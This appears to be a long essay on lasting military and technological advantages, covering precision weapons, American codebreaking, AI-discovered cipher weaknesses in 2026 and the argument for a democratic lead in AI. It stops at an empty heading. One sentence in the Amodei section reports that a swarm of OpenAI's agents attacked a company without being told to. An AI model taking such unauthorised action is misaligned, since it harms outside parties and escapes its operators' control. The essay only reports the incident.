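In the 1990s the United States found that it could bomb a country for weeks with hardly any American deaths. NATO's campaign over Kosovo lasted 78 days, and for much of it pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most Serbian guns. President Slobodan Milošević then withdrew his forces from the province. Haulman (2015), an air force historian, calls Kosovo the first air campaign to produce victory without ground troops and notes that it caused no American casualties.

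In *Virtual War* (2000), Michael Ignatieff asked whether citizens who risk nothing in a war will bother to restrain the government that wages it. On this argument, accurate weapons weaken three of the usual restraints on a democracy's use of force. Its own soldiers do not die, there are fewer pictures of dead civilians, and allies who would refuse to join an invasion may agree to an air campaign. An early hint of this came in June 1972, when American aircraft destroyed the generators of a North Vietnamese power station without breaching the dam underneath. Commanders would not have been allowed to attack the station without accurate weapons.

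The figures loosely fit the argument. The political scientists Sidita Kushi and Monica Toft counted almost 400 American military interventions from 1776 to 2019, half of them since 1950 and more than a quarter since the Cold War ended. That is at most about 2.5 a year from 1950 to 1989, and at least 3.3 a year over the next three decades.

But the Soviet Union had also disappeared, and many scholars think that is enough to explain the interventions. An American president who attacked a Soviet client during the Cold War risked a confrontation with Moscow. In November 1990 the Soviet Union voted at the United Nations to authorise force against Iraq, a country it had armed. The first interventions after the Berlin Wall fell also relied heavily on soldiers, so the United States could hardly have been counting on bombs to spare it casualties. It sent about 26,000 troops into Panama in December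 1989, and roughly as many to Somalia three years later.

Russia's record also shows that a government can bomb freely without accurate weapons. Russian aircraft and artillery flattened Grozny, the Chechen capital, with mostly unguided munitions, and Russian crews dropped many unguided bombs on Aleppo. Precision reduces the political risk of using force only for leaders who fear losing pilots, voters or allies.

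The United States probably intervened more often because the Cold War had ended, and precision weapons explain how it fought. But a few campaigns seem to have depended on the weapons. In August 1998 President Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan, two countries he had no intention of invading. On the first night of the Kosovo campaign he told Americans that he did not intend to send troops to fight there. Nineteen NATO governments probably would not have agreed to bomb Belgrade with weapons as inaccurate as those of 1965. The drone attacks in Pakistan, where the United States was not at war, are an even clearer case.

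The lead was less useful for making threats. Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait in 1991, Milošević refused NATO's terms in 1999, and Saddam refused to give up power in 2003, although both men could see what American aircraft would do. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues in *Cheap Threats* (2016) that a threat persuades partly by showing that the side making it is willing to make sacrifices. If bombing requires little sacrifice from the United States, a threat to bomb gives the target little evidence of whether the Americans would persist once the war became harder. Milošević, for example, could reasonably hope to outlast them.

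The actual use of force worked better. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a participant in the 1995 Bosnian peace talks who thought the precision of NATO's bombing had "made a real difference" to the talks. But Croatian and Bosnian troops were also advancing on the ground at the time. In 1999, Milošević had also lost Russia's diplomatic support and knew that NATO was starting to discuss an invasion.

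### China builds missiles

Chinese officers watched the Gulf War closely because Iraq's army had the same kind of equipment as theirs. In January 1993 China's leader, Jiang Zemin, and his commanders adopted a new military strategy. The army, which had once planned to wear down a Soviet invasion deep inside China, would now prepare for short, local wars under modern, "especially high-technology", conditions.

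Two crises gave the policy money and urgency. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan's main ports to frighten voters before the island's first direct presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft-carrier groups to the area. China ended the exercises without attacking, and Taiwan elected the candidate China disliked. This is weak evidence that the carriers deterred China, which probably had not planned to attack. But the crisis showed Chinese commanders that they could neither track nor threaten an American carrier. Three years later the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and few people in China believed it was an accident. Chinese leaders responded by speeding up weapons programmes aimed at American strengths.

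China got its quickest results from missiles on lorries, which it could build without first matching the American air force. By American estimates, it had a few dozen short-range ballistic missiles in the mid-1990s and more than a thousand by 2010. It then developed the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit ships. Hitting a moving ship this way requires sensors to update its position while the missile is in flight. In August 2020 China fired anti-ship missiles into the South China Sea, and the American commander in the Pacific later said it had aimed at a moving target. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles, which can reach American bases in Japan.

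Chinese strategists reached much the same conclusion as Ogarkov. Watts cites a 2001 Chinese military textbook that argues precision weapons can have a strategic effect like that of nuclear weapons, without the political risk of using nuclear weapons.

### Russia and the weaker states

Russia could not afford to follow the same course in the 1990s, so it relied more on its nuclear weapons. In June 1999, weeks after NATO's bombing of Serbia ended, Russian forces held an exercise in which they turned to nuclear strikes after failing to stop a conventional NATO attack. The military doctrine of April 2000 reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to a large conventional attack that threatened the country's security. NATO had made the same choice in the 1950s, when it was weaker on the ground. Ogarkov had thought that precise conventional weapons would make nuclear weapons less important,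 but Russia's generals decided that nuclear weapons mattered more when only their rival had enough precise conventional ones.

Russia rebuilt its conventional forces after oil prices recovered. On 7 October 2015 its warships in the Caspian Sea fired 26 cruise missiles at targets in Syria, about 1,500 kilometres away. American officials said that a few had crashed in Iran, which Russia denied. Russian aircraft already in Syria could have bombed Iraqi or Syrian rebels far more cheaply, so the launch was largely a demonstration to NATO.

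Smaller opponents of the United States had even less chance of matching it. Watts argued in 2007 that the American lead had left them with two unpleasant options: trying to get nuclear weapons, or fighting as guerrillas and terrorists. The war in Iraq supports his point about guerrillas and terrorists. American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, then spent eight years fighting insurgents who hid among civilians and presented few suitable targets for guided bombs. His point about nuclear weapons is harder to prove, because North Korea and Iran both began their nuclear programmes before the Gulf War, though the fate of Saddam Hussein may have made them more determined.

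### Why the lead lasted so long

In the early 1990s, many American analysts expected other countries to copy precision warfare quickly. Twenty years later, Watts found that long-range precision strike was still "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military". Groves and Bush had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb, expecting the American monopoly to last twenty years when it lasted four.

The length of the lead depends on what counts as catching up.

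| Technology | United States | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | 1968 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 7 years |
| Conventional long-range cruise missile, first use in war | January 1991 | Russia, October 2015 | nearly 25 years |
| Worldwide satellite navigation system | 1995 | China, 2020 | 25 years |

Russia also completed its own satellite navigation system at the end of 1995, but satellites wear out, and by 2001 it had too few left to be of much use. It restored the full set only in 2011. The American monopoly on the whole chain of sensors, communications and weapons probably lasted 25 to 30 years, from the Gulf War until China could strike ships and bases in its own region. No rival can yet carry out precision strikes in large numbers on another continent, as the United States has done since the 2000s.

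Watts gives lack of need as one reason. The United States fights far from home and has had to hunt for individual people across several countries. Britain and France had the engineers to build a similar system but did not want to pay for it, and they could rely on the American one.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a more general explanation, arguing that a new way of fighting spreads slowly when it is expensive and requires armed forces to reorganise. The atomic bomb was very expensive, but a government could give it to a small special force and leave the rest of its military unchanged. Precision warfare requires pilots, intelligence officers and ground commanders to share information within minutes, and to give up skills and habits that earned them promotion. The US Air Force's own delay in adopting precision warfare after 1972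 supports Horowitz's argument, since it already had the guided bombs.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, emphasizes the complexity of modern weapons by comparing the battleship *Dreadnought* with the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany could match *Dreadnought* in under three years because shipyards, steelworks and gunmakers were doing similar work for other customers. A modern fighter depends on millions of lines of software and on engine parts that only a few firms know how to make. Much of that knowledge exists only in the heads and routines of experienced teams, so spies cannot steal it by copying plans. China had obtained large amounts of data on American aircraft by hacking, but its own stealth fighter entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and initially used Russian engines.

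This account fits the Soviet Union of the 1980s, whose engineers understood the reconnaissance-strike complex but could not build the computers for it. It fits the cheaper parts of the chain less well, because a state or armed group can now buy cameras, satellite images and navigation receivers that only a superpower had in 1991. The complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe makes the best aircraft and the complete network hard to copy, but it does not prevent others from hitting a known building with a single missile.

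### When everyone has them

In July 2006 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, damaged an Israeli warship with a Chinese-designed guided missile that Iran had supplied. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles struck Saudi Arabia's main oil-processing plant and briefly halved the country's output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, and the United States blamed Iran. Four months later Iran fired ballistic missiles at an Iraqi base that housed American troops, hitting buildings and hangars and leaving more than a hundred soldiers with brain injuries. From November 2023 the Houthis attacked merchant ships in the Red Sea, sinking several and forcing much of the shipping between Asia and Europe to go around Africa.

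Watts had predicted in 2013 that short-range guided weapons would spread in this way, since oil plants and air bases do not move and an attacker can look up their coordinates. The United States had bombed such targets for years without facing similar attacks. Doubleday (2019) reported in *DARPA advancing 'Assault Breaker II' to test technologies underpinning multi-domain operations* that DARPA was working on a successor to Assault Breaker, this time to get past Russian and Chinese defences.

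Guided weapons seem to have favoured the attacker only when the attacker alone had them. Watts thought in 2007 that they gave the attacker an advantage because only one or two need to get through. That was true for the Americans in Iraq, whose enemy had almost none. The war in Ukraine has been the first long war in which both sides had guided weapons in large numbers. There, drones spot nearly everything that moves near the front, and tanks that gather for an attack come under fire within minutes. From the end of 2022 the front line moved very little relative to the number of soldiers killed.

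The Russian and Ukrainian armies have also learned to disrupt satellite-guided weapons. GPS signals come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres up and are extremely faint on the ground, so a modest transmitter near the front can drown them out. A weapon that loses the signal has to rely on its gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose errors grow with every second of flight. A stronger transmitter can imitate the signals and feed the weapon a false position. Daniel Patt, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, told a congressional committee in March 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, at first hit its target about 70 per cent of the time in Ukraine, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. Each shell cost around 100,000 dollars.

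Laser-guided shells still worked if a drone could stay close enough to mark the target. Engineers on both sides fitted better antennas, and by 2025 both armies were flying large numbers of small drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fibre, which leaves no radio signal to jam.

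## American superiority in codebreaking, 1945 to 2026

American superiority in codebreaking lasted for decades against some countries, but the United States lost most of it against the Soviet Union within a year. It can last that long because governments usually discover much later, or never, that someone else is reading their messages. In Ukraine, by contrast, soldiers could see within weeks that jamming had made a weapon useless, and their engineers started on a remedy.

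### The Soviet messages

During the Second World War the US Army collected Soviet diplomatic telegrams that it could not read. Moscow had used one-time pads since 1927, when Britain published Soviet telegrams it had decrypted. A clerk turned each word into digits with a codebook, then added the digits printed on a page of the pad, without carrying. But in early 1942, with the German army still close to Moscow, the Soviet factory that printed the pads duplicated tens of thousands of pages, so clerks used the same digits twice.

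Suppose two clerks encipher the code groups 341 and 702 with the same pad digits, 895. Adding without carrying, they get 136 and 597. An eavesdropper who subtracts the second result from the first without borrowing gets 649, which is also 341 minus 702 by the same method. The pad digits cancel, so the eavesdropper can start guessing which common words would produce that difference.

American codebreakers used this method, in a project later called Venona, to read all or part of about 3,000 messages, most of them years old. In December 1946 the codebreaker Meredith Gardner decoded a 1944 telegram listing scientists on the Manhattan Project. In 1949 the decrypts led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, by which time the Soviet Union had already used his description of the bomb. Moscow learned of Venona from its own spies but could do nothing about it, because the Americans already had the telegrams.

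The Americans and British also broke several cipher machines that the Soviet armed forces and police were still using. Historians at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency founded in 1952, have written that the results compared well with those of the war against Germany. Then, during 1948, the Soviet systems became unreadable one after another. The worst day, which the codebreakers remembered as Black Friday, was 29 October, in the fifth month of the Berlin blockade.

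The likely culprit was William Weisband, a Russian-speaking linguist who worked among the codebreakers and had spied for Moscow since the 1930s. According to notes that a former Soviet intelligence officer made from archive files, Weisband's information led to new Soviet defensive measures, though Moscow may have planned some of the changes anyway. The FBI traced Weisband in 1950 through a man whom the Venona telegrams had exposed. The government did not want to discuss codebreaking in court, so it never charged him with spying. He served a year for ignoring a grand jury summons.

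North Korea's invasion of the South, twenty months after Black Friday, surprised Washington. If the Americans had still been able to read the lost ciphers, they might have seen Soviet weapons and advisers moving into North Korea. They would probably not have seen Stalin's messages to Kim Il Sung, since Moscow protected its most important diplomatic traffic with one-time pads. The Americans also had hardly anyone working on North Korea's own communications, and nobody had translated the few messages they had intercepted that spring. On 19 June 1950 the CIA reported that North Korea was strong enough to take Seoul, but it did not predict an attack.

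Within weeks of North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, American codebreakers were reading North Korean army messages, which helped outnumbered troops around Pusan move their reserves to the right places. That autumn the codebreakers saw signs in Chinese civilian telegrams that armies were moving towards Korea. General MacArthur's headquarters discounted the danger, and the Chinese offensive still came as a shock.

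Black Friday left American officials guessing about Soviet intentions as their fear grew. Nitze's team had very little current Soviet traffic against which to check the forecasts in NSC 68. Better intelligence might have calmed Washington, as the Japanese telegrams had steadied Hughes in 1921, but it might equally have confirmed the fear.

### A company in Zug

Over the years, more than 120 governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a firm in the Swiss town of Zug. Boris Hagelin, its Swedish founder, had supplied the US Army during the Second World War. In the 1950s he agreed with an old friend, the American codebreaker William Friedman, to restrict which countries could buy his best models. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for about 5.75 million dollars.

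Some customers for the mechanical Hagelin machines received instructions that recommended poor settings, which weakened their encryption. From 1967 the company sold electronic machines whose inner workings the NSA designed. These machines combined a message with a long stream of characters that was supposed to look random and almost never repeat. In the rigged models, the stream had hidden regularities that left a codebreaker with far fewer possibilities to try.

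Friendly governments got sound versions of the machines. Other customers would not notice the weakness in theirs, as an example with invented numbers shows. A computer testing a million settings a second would need about 36,000 years to try every setting of a machine with 2⁶⁰ of them. If a hidden regularity cuts the settings worth trying to 2³⁰, the same computer needs 18 minutes. The customer still sees a machine with 2⁶⁰ settings and output that passes the usual tests.

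Most of the firm's engineers did not know. In 1977 one of them repaired weaknesses in Syria's machines. The company dismissed him after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian traffic.

Most of the public evidence comes from an internal CIA history that the *Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters obtained in 2020. The history calls the operation "the intelligence coup of the century", though the CIA had reason to flatter its own work. Even so, it acknowledges a large limit, which is that the Soviet Union and China never bought the machines.

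At Camp David in September 1978, President Carter brought Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel together for thirteen days, while the NSA read Sadat's messages to Cairo. The United States had also read a delegation's messages during the Washington conference of 1921, but at Camp David it was a mediator. Knowing how far Sadat would go could help Carter judge what to ask of Begin, but no public document ties a particular proposal to a decrypt. The talks nearly failed on 15 September when Sadat packed to leave, which Carter could learn without codebreaking. He went to Sadat's cabin and persuaded him to stay.

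During the Falklands war of 1982, the United States passed intelligence from Argentina's cipher machines to Britain. Britain also intercepted Argentine messages itself, and learned on 31 March that an invasion fleet would arrive in two days. Ronald Reagan telephoned General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, but Galtieri refused to call off the invasion, so the warning did not prevent it.

On 3 April a former British minister, Ted Rowlands, told the House of Commons that Britain had been reading Argentine telegrams for years. Argentina suspected that its Crypto AG cipher machines were the source of the leak. The company sent a mathematician who was working with the NSA to Buenos Aires to say that the leak must have come from an old voice scrambler, and Argentina kept buying the company's machines.

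On 5 April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin nightclub killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. On 14 April, the day American aircraft attacked Libya, President Reagan publicly described intercepted messages between Tripoli and the Libyan mission in East Berlin that ordered the nightclub bombing, announced it and reported its success. Codebreaking made it easier to use force in this case because it gave Reagan proof of who was responsible, at least for listeners willing to believe him. He disclosed some of the secret intelligence to persuade the public.

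Iran, another customer, grew suspicious. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know who owned the firm, and held him for nine months. The company paid a million dollars for his release. The press coverage led several governments to suspend their contracts, but Iran soon resumed buying. The BND sold its share, and the CIA kept the business until 2018.

The Crypto AG operation was the longest-lasting American advantage in codebreaking, and it depended on trust in Swiss neutrality. Its victims included NATO members such as Italy and Turkey. Its exposure in 2020 embarrassed Switzerland, where a parliamentary inquiry found that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the operation since 1993. The exposure caused no serious rupture between the United States and its allies, perhaps because the operation had ended two years earlier.

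### "Nobody but us"

The Swiss operation worked because outsiders bought special machines. By the 1990s, banks, armies and private citizens everywhere were beginning to use the same software, so a flaw that exposed a foreign ministry also exposed American companies. The NSA responded by considering whether anyone else could exploit a flaw. Michael Hayden, its director from 1999 to 2005, later described a weakness that only someone with "four acres of Cray computers" could use. The agency could safely leave such a flaw alone because only it had the necessary computers. Its staff called this category NOBUS, for "nobody but us".

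The United States had already tried something similar by law. It classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the early 1990s exporters could readily sell software abroad only if its keys were 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find one using idle computers. Browsers for American users could use 128-bit keys, which take 2⁸⁸ times as long to search. Companies complained that foreign customers would buy elsewhere, and the government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

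The weak export-grade ciphers stayed in the software for years. In 2015 researchers showed that they could trick some browsers into using them, and that more than a third of trusted secure websites, including the NSA's public site, still supported them. Breaking one site's 512-bit export key took about seven hours of rented computing, which cost around 100 dollars.

In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG at the NSA's urging. It uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can work out the generator's internal state from a little of its output and then predict everything that follows. Outsiders cannot calculate d, but whoever chose the points could have known it. Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion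 that the NSA knew d. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had used the generator with a Q of its own. In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's code and replaced that Q with another, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change in 2015.

The worst failure came from stolen tools. EternalBlue, an NSA program, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing and could take over a machine without its user clicking on anything. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency, but many organisations had not installed the fix when the group released EternalBlue a month later.

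On 12 May the WannaCry program, which used EternalBlue to spread by itself, began locking files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. On 27 June attackers hid NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread far beyond Ukraine and did an estimated $10 billion in damage. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence.

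Two of the American government's adversaries had thus used one of its secrets to attack hospitals and shipping companies. The public still does not know who the Shadow Brokers were. A Chinese group had obtained NSA tools without their help. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that the group was using versions of the tools by March 2016, probably after capturing them during an attack.

A 2017 study by the research institute RAND examined a private collection of secret software flaws and estimated that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 per cent of such a stock in a year. At that rate, a flaw kept for five years has about a one in four chance of becoming public. Keeping one may still be worthwhile, since it is unlikely to become public in any given year. But the estimate leaves out theft, which is how the United States lost its exclusive hold on EternalBlue, and it predates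 AI models that search for flaws.

### AI and the ciphers, 2026

An early sign of how AI would affect the "nobody but us" policy came in July 2026, with an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme not yet deployed. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered working keys for a small test version in a few hours on one server. A separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

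On 30 November Anthropic published a result about more important ciphers. Most secure web traffic has long relied on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. The leading replacements use lattices. In the basic lattice puzzle, an attacker sees a table of numbers A and a list b = As + e, all calculated as remainders after division by a fixed number, and must find the secret s. Ordinary algebra would reveal s if b did not include e, a list of small random errors. NIST's standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA give the table a regular pattern to keep keys short, but the pattern may also help an attacker.

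An internal version of Claude found a quantum algorithm that exploits this pattern. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows far more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers called the attack "galactic", meaning that it outperforms other methods only on impossibly large problems. Martin (2026) writes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the lowest security level, which its designers intended to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key.

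The worry is about the future, because the standards' resistance to quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if someone scaled them up. CIRG also expects the attack to improve. The panel still recommended switching to the new standards, preferably at their highest security levels and combined with schemes based on other mathematics. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and three of its four papers support the security of lattice schemes. On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic chose to make the possible weakness public, and gave the panel its results two weeks before publication.

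The company and its competitors handled another set of discoveries very differently. On 2 December the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch at once. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice work. The British agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels.

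Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there, and they do not affect the new standards. The companies did not name any cipher and are withholding their methods.

Outsiders have had to work from hints. The NSA has told operators to remove several encryption methods, some common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone has broken them (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). It accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. The cryptographer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, adds that the security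 expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that one such curve, P-256, was broken. But cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack takes less work than expected, even if nobody could carry it out. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advice.

The inference about elliptic curves is plausible, but nobody with access has confirmed it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Outsiders do not know whether the attack needs a quantum computer, or whether the NSA had found the weaknesses first. If it had, it was keeping secret weaknesses in encryption that Americans also depended on, until two companies came across them.

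The government has since tried to restore some of the secrecy. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency is considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the research. Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the government could not maintain a monopoly over math because foreign companies could do the same work.

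He is probably right about the long run. Two American companies found the weaknesses independently, and a Reuters source cited estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. Foreign codebreakers also know from the announcement that there is something to find, just as Soviet physicists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. A pause could still help if it gives banks and governments a few more months to change their ciphers, but it cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied, as the Soviet Union learned from Venona.

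Since 1945 codebreaking has helped American leaders to bargain, to aid an ally and to justify an air strike. Because it had to stay secret, it has not visibly deterred anyone, and it did not provoke an arms race like the one that followed *Dreadnought*. It became dangerous when the secret got out, in 1948 and 2017, and in 2017 much of the damage fell on people who had no part in the contest. This time the Americans have given some warning. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new ciphers by the middle of 2027, while in June President Trump set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems.

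## The case for a democratic lead in AI, and how large the lead is

Anthropic, one of the two companies that reported new weaknesses in current ciphers in December 2026, has made the most detailed case for keeping democracies well ahead of China in AI. Parts of that case are more than ten years old and began with a philosopher's question about how quickly AI might improve. They now support a policy of keeping advanced chips out of China.

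### From Bostrom to Anthropic

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far cleverer than people would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the answer depended on how far ahead the leader was and on the length of the takeoff, the time AI took to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasted a few days, the leader would finish before anyone else had started, but if it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time and probably none would dominate. Bostrom preferred international collaboration to a national race.

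In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent machines to speed up weapons research so much that a century of military progress would take less than ten years. A country one to three years ahead would then outclass all others, and a few months might be enough if the takeoff was fast. He argues that a lead would also help with safety, because a country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its machines. A two-month lead would be too short for that.

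In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published the same year, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed an alliance of democracies that would build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The alliance would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported it, until even hostile governments were better off giving up the contest. At best, he wrote, this might lead to an "eternal 1991", an allusion to the year the Soviet Union broke up.

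*2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the abilities American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI rules and trade. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese hackers have got further into other countries' infrastructure, and cheap Chinese AI runs much of the developing world's economy.

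Amodei then changed his position. In January 2026 he thought slowing AI down was impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked a company without being told to. But he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of China, according to Bauschard. On this view, a larger lead would give democracies more time to work on safety.

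The case for a democratic lead is strong. AI will soon do much of the work of scientists, engineers and hackers, so whoever has the best AI will have the best weapons. A dictatorship with that lead can dominate other countries and watch its own people more closely than any secret police could. If an alliance of democracies leads instead, dictatorships will not dare to attack it and will have good reason to negotiate, and the alliance can be careful because nobody is close behind. This argument assumes that the lead becomes military power, the rival reacts with caution, the leader behaves well, and the lead lasts.

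### Who is arguing for it

The companies that argue for a lead compete with Chinese ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar point, telling a Chinese state newspaper that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

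Anthropic's interest in this conclusion does not make it false, and some of what the company has done cost it money. In September 2025 it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies anywhere in the world. A coordinated slowdown would probably hurt the leading company more than its rivals. The chip controls that Anthropic supports also hurt Nvidia, another American company, which has lobbied hard against them. Anthropic's interest matters most where the evidence is thinnest, in forecasts of how dangerous a Chinese lead would be and how long an American one could last. Fisher had a similar interest when he told the King how far Britain was ahead, because he wanted more ships.

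### From a better model to better weapons

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and thinks superintelligence could produce an equal lead in one to three years.

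The Gulf War shows how much a technological lead can help in battle. But the United States had had laser-guided bombs since 1968, and it needed most of the years until 1991 to build an air force around them. In 1948 it had the atomic bomb but few crews who could have hit a target with it. If AI follows the same course, a country could have the best model for years before its armed forces benefited much from it.

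Anthropic replies that AI is software, so when a model gets better at finding targets, breaking into computers or steering swarms of drones, the government that controls it can field the improvement "in weeks, not years". This is the best reason to think that AI differs from the older cases. An air force that already has drones can load a better program into them without building a new factory, and a hacker needs only a computer. Anthropic reports that the Chinese army is already using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate unmanned vehicles.

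However, quick fielding also helps the side that is behind. In Ukraine, Russian jammers ruined the Excalibur shell in about six weeks, and both armies have been updating their drones ever since. Software also cannot make up for drones that a country has not built. Bauschard complains that Amodei moves straight from a better model to military domination, leaving out the minerals, factories, energy, engineers and logistics needed to get there. China is strong in most of these. The think tank of the American bank JPMorganChase says the United States is betting that the most capable models will give it an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that wide adoption, and AI built into physical machines, will matter more.

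The bank's distinction suggests that a lead in models would matter first in hacking, codebreaking and intelligence analysis. These need little besides computers and skill, so a better model would help almost at once. A war over Taiwan would also need large supplies of ships, missiles and ammunition, so the best model could help less than a second-best one in a country with more shipyards.

### Deterring China and bargaining with it

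A lead in hacking also deters less than other kinds of lead. If a government threatened to exploit a flaw in China's power grid, Chinese engineers would look for the flaw, just as an enemy changes a code after learning it has been broken. A general reputation for skill at hacking might deter a little, as Soviet leaders feared American atomic bombs without knowing how many there were. But Stalin still blockaded Berlin, because he expected his position in Germany to get worse if he waited. Chinese leaders might reason the same way if they thought they were losing their chance to take Taiwan.

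Besides deterrence, Anthropic expects a large American lead to offer the best prospects for engaging China on AI safety. Aschenbrenner cites nuclear history in support. He writes that the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an international agreement against the spread of the bomb, backed by American military power. He considers this the only path that has been shown to work.

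The dates weaken his argument. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan while it had a monopoly, and the Soviet Union rejected it. President Eisenhower offered peaceful nuclear technology in 1953, four years after the first Soviet bomb test. The two superpowers together drafted the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. American pressure did later stop Taiwan and South Korea from building bombs, but both relied on the United States for protection. The treaty is thus a precedent for two rivals agreeing to restrain weaker states, not for one rival restraining the other. Sharing peaceful technology also carried a risk, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

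Beijing has so far reacted to the AI proposals much as Moscow did to Baruch's. Two days after Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Amodei had asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China. In a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he wrote that these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. He also wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Communist Party newspaper that the two requests contradict each other.

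Pursuing a lead and agreeing on limits need not conflict, since the United States and the Soviet Union did both. But their agreements came when both had large arsenals. The first practical step on AI has also come without a commanding American lead. In September 2026, when the best Chinese models were a few months behind, the White House took steps towards a hotline for the American and Chinese governments to report AI incidents. Amodei (2026) applauded this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

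### How the leader would behave

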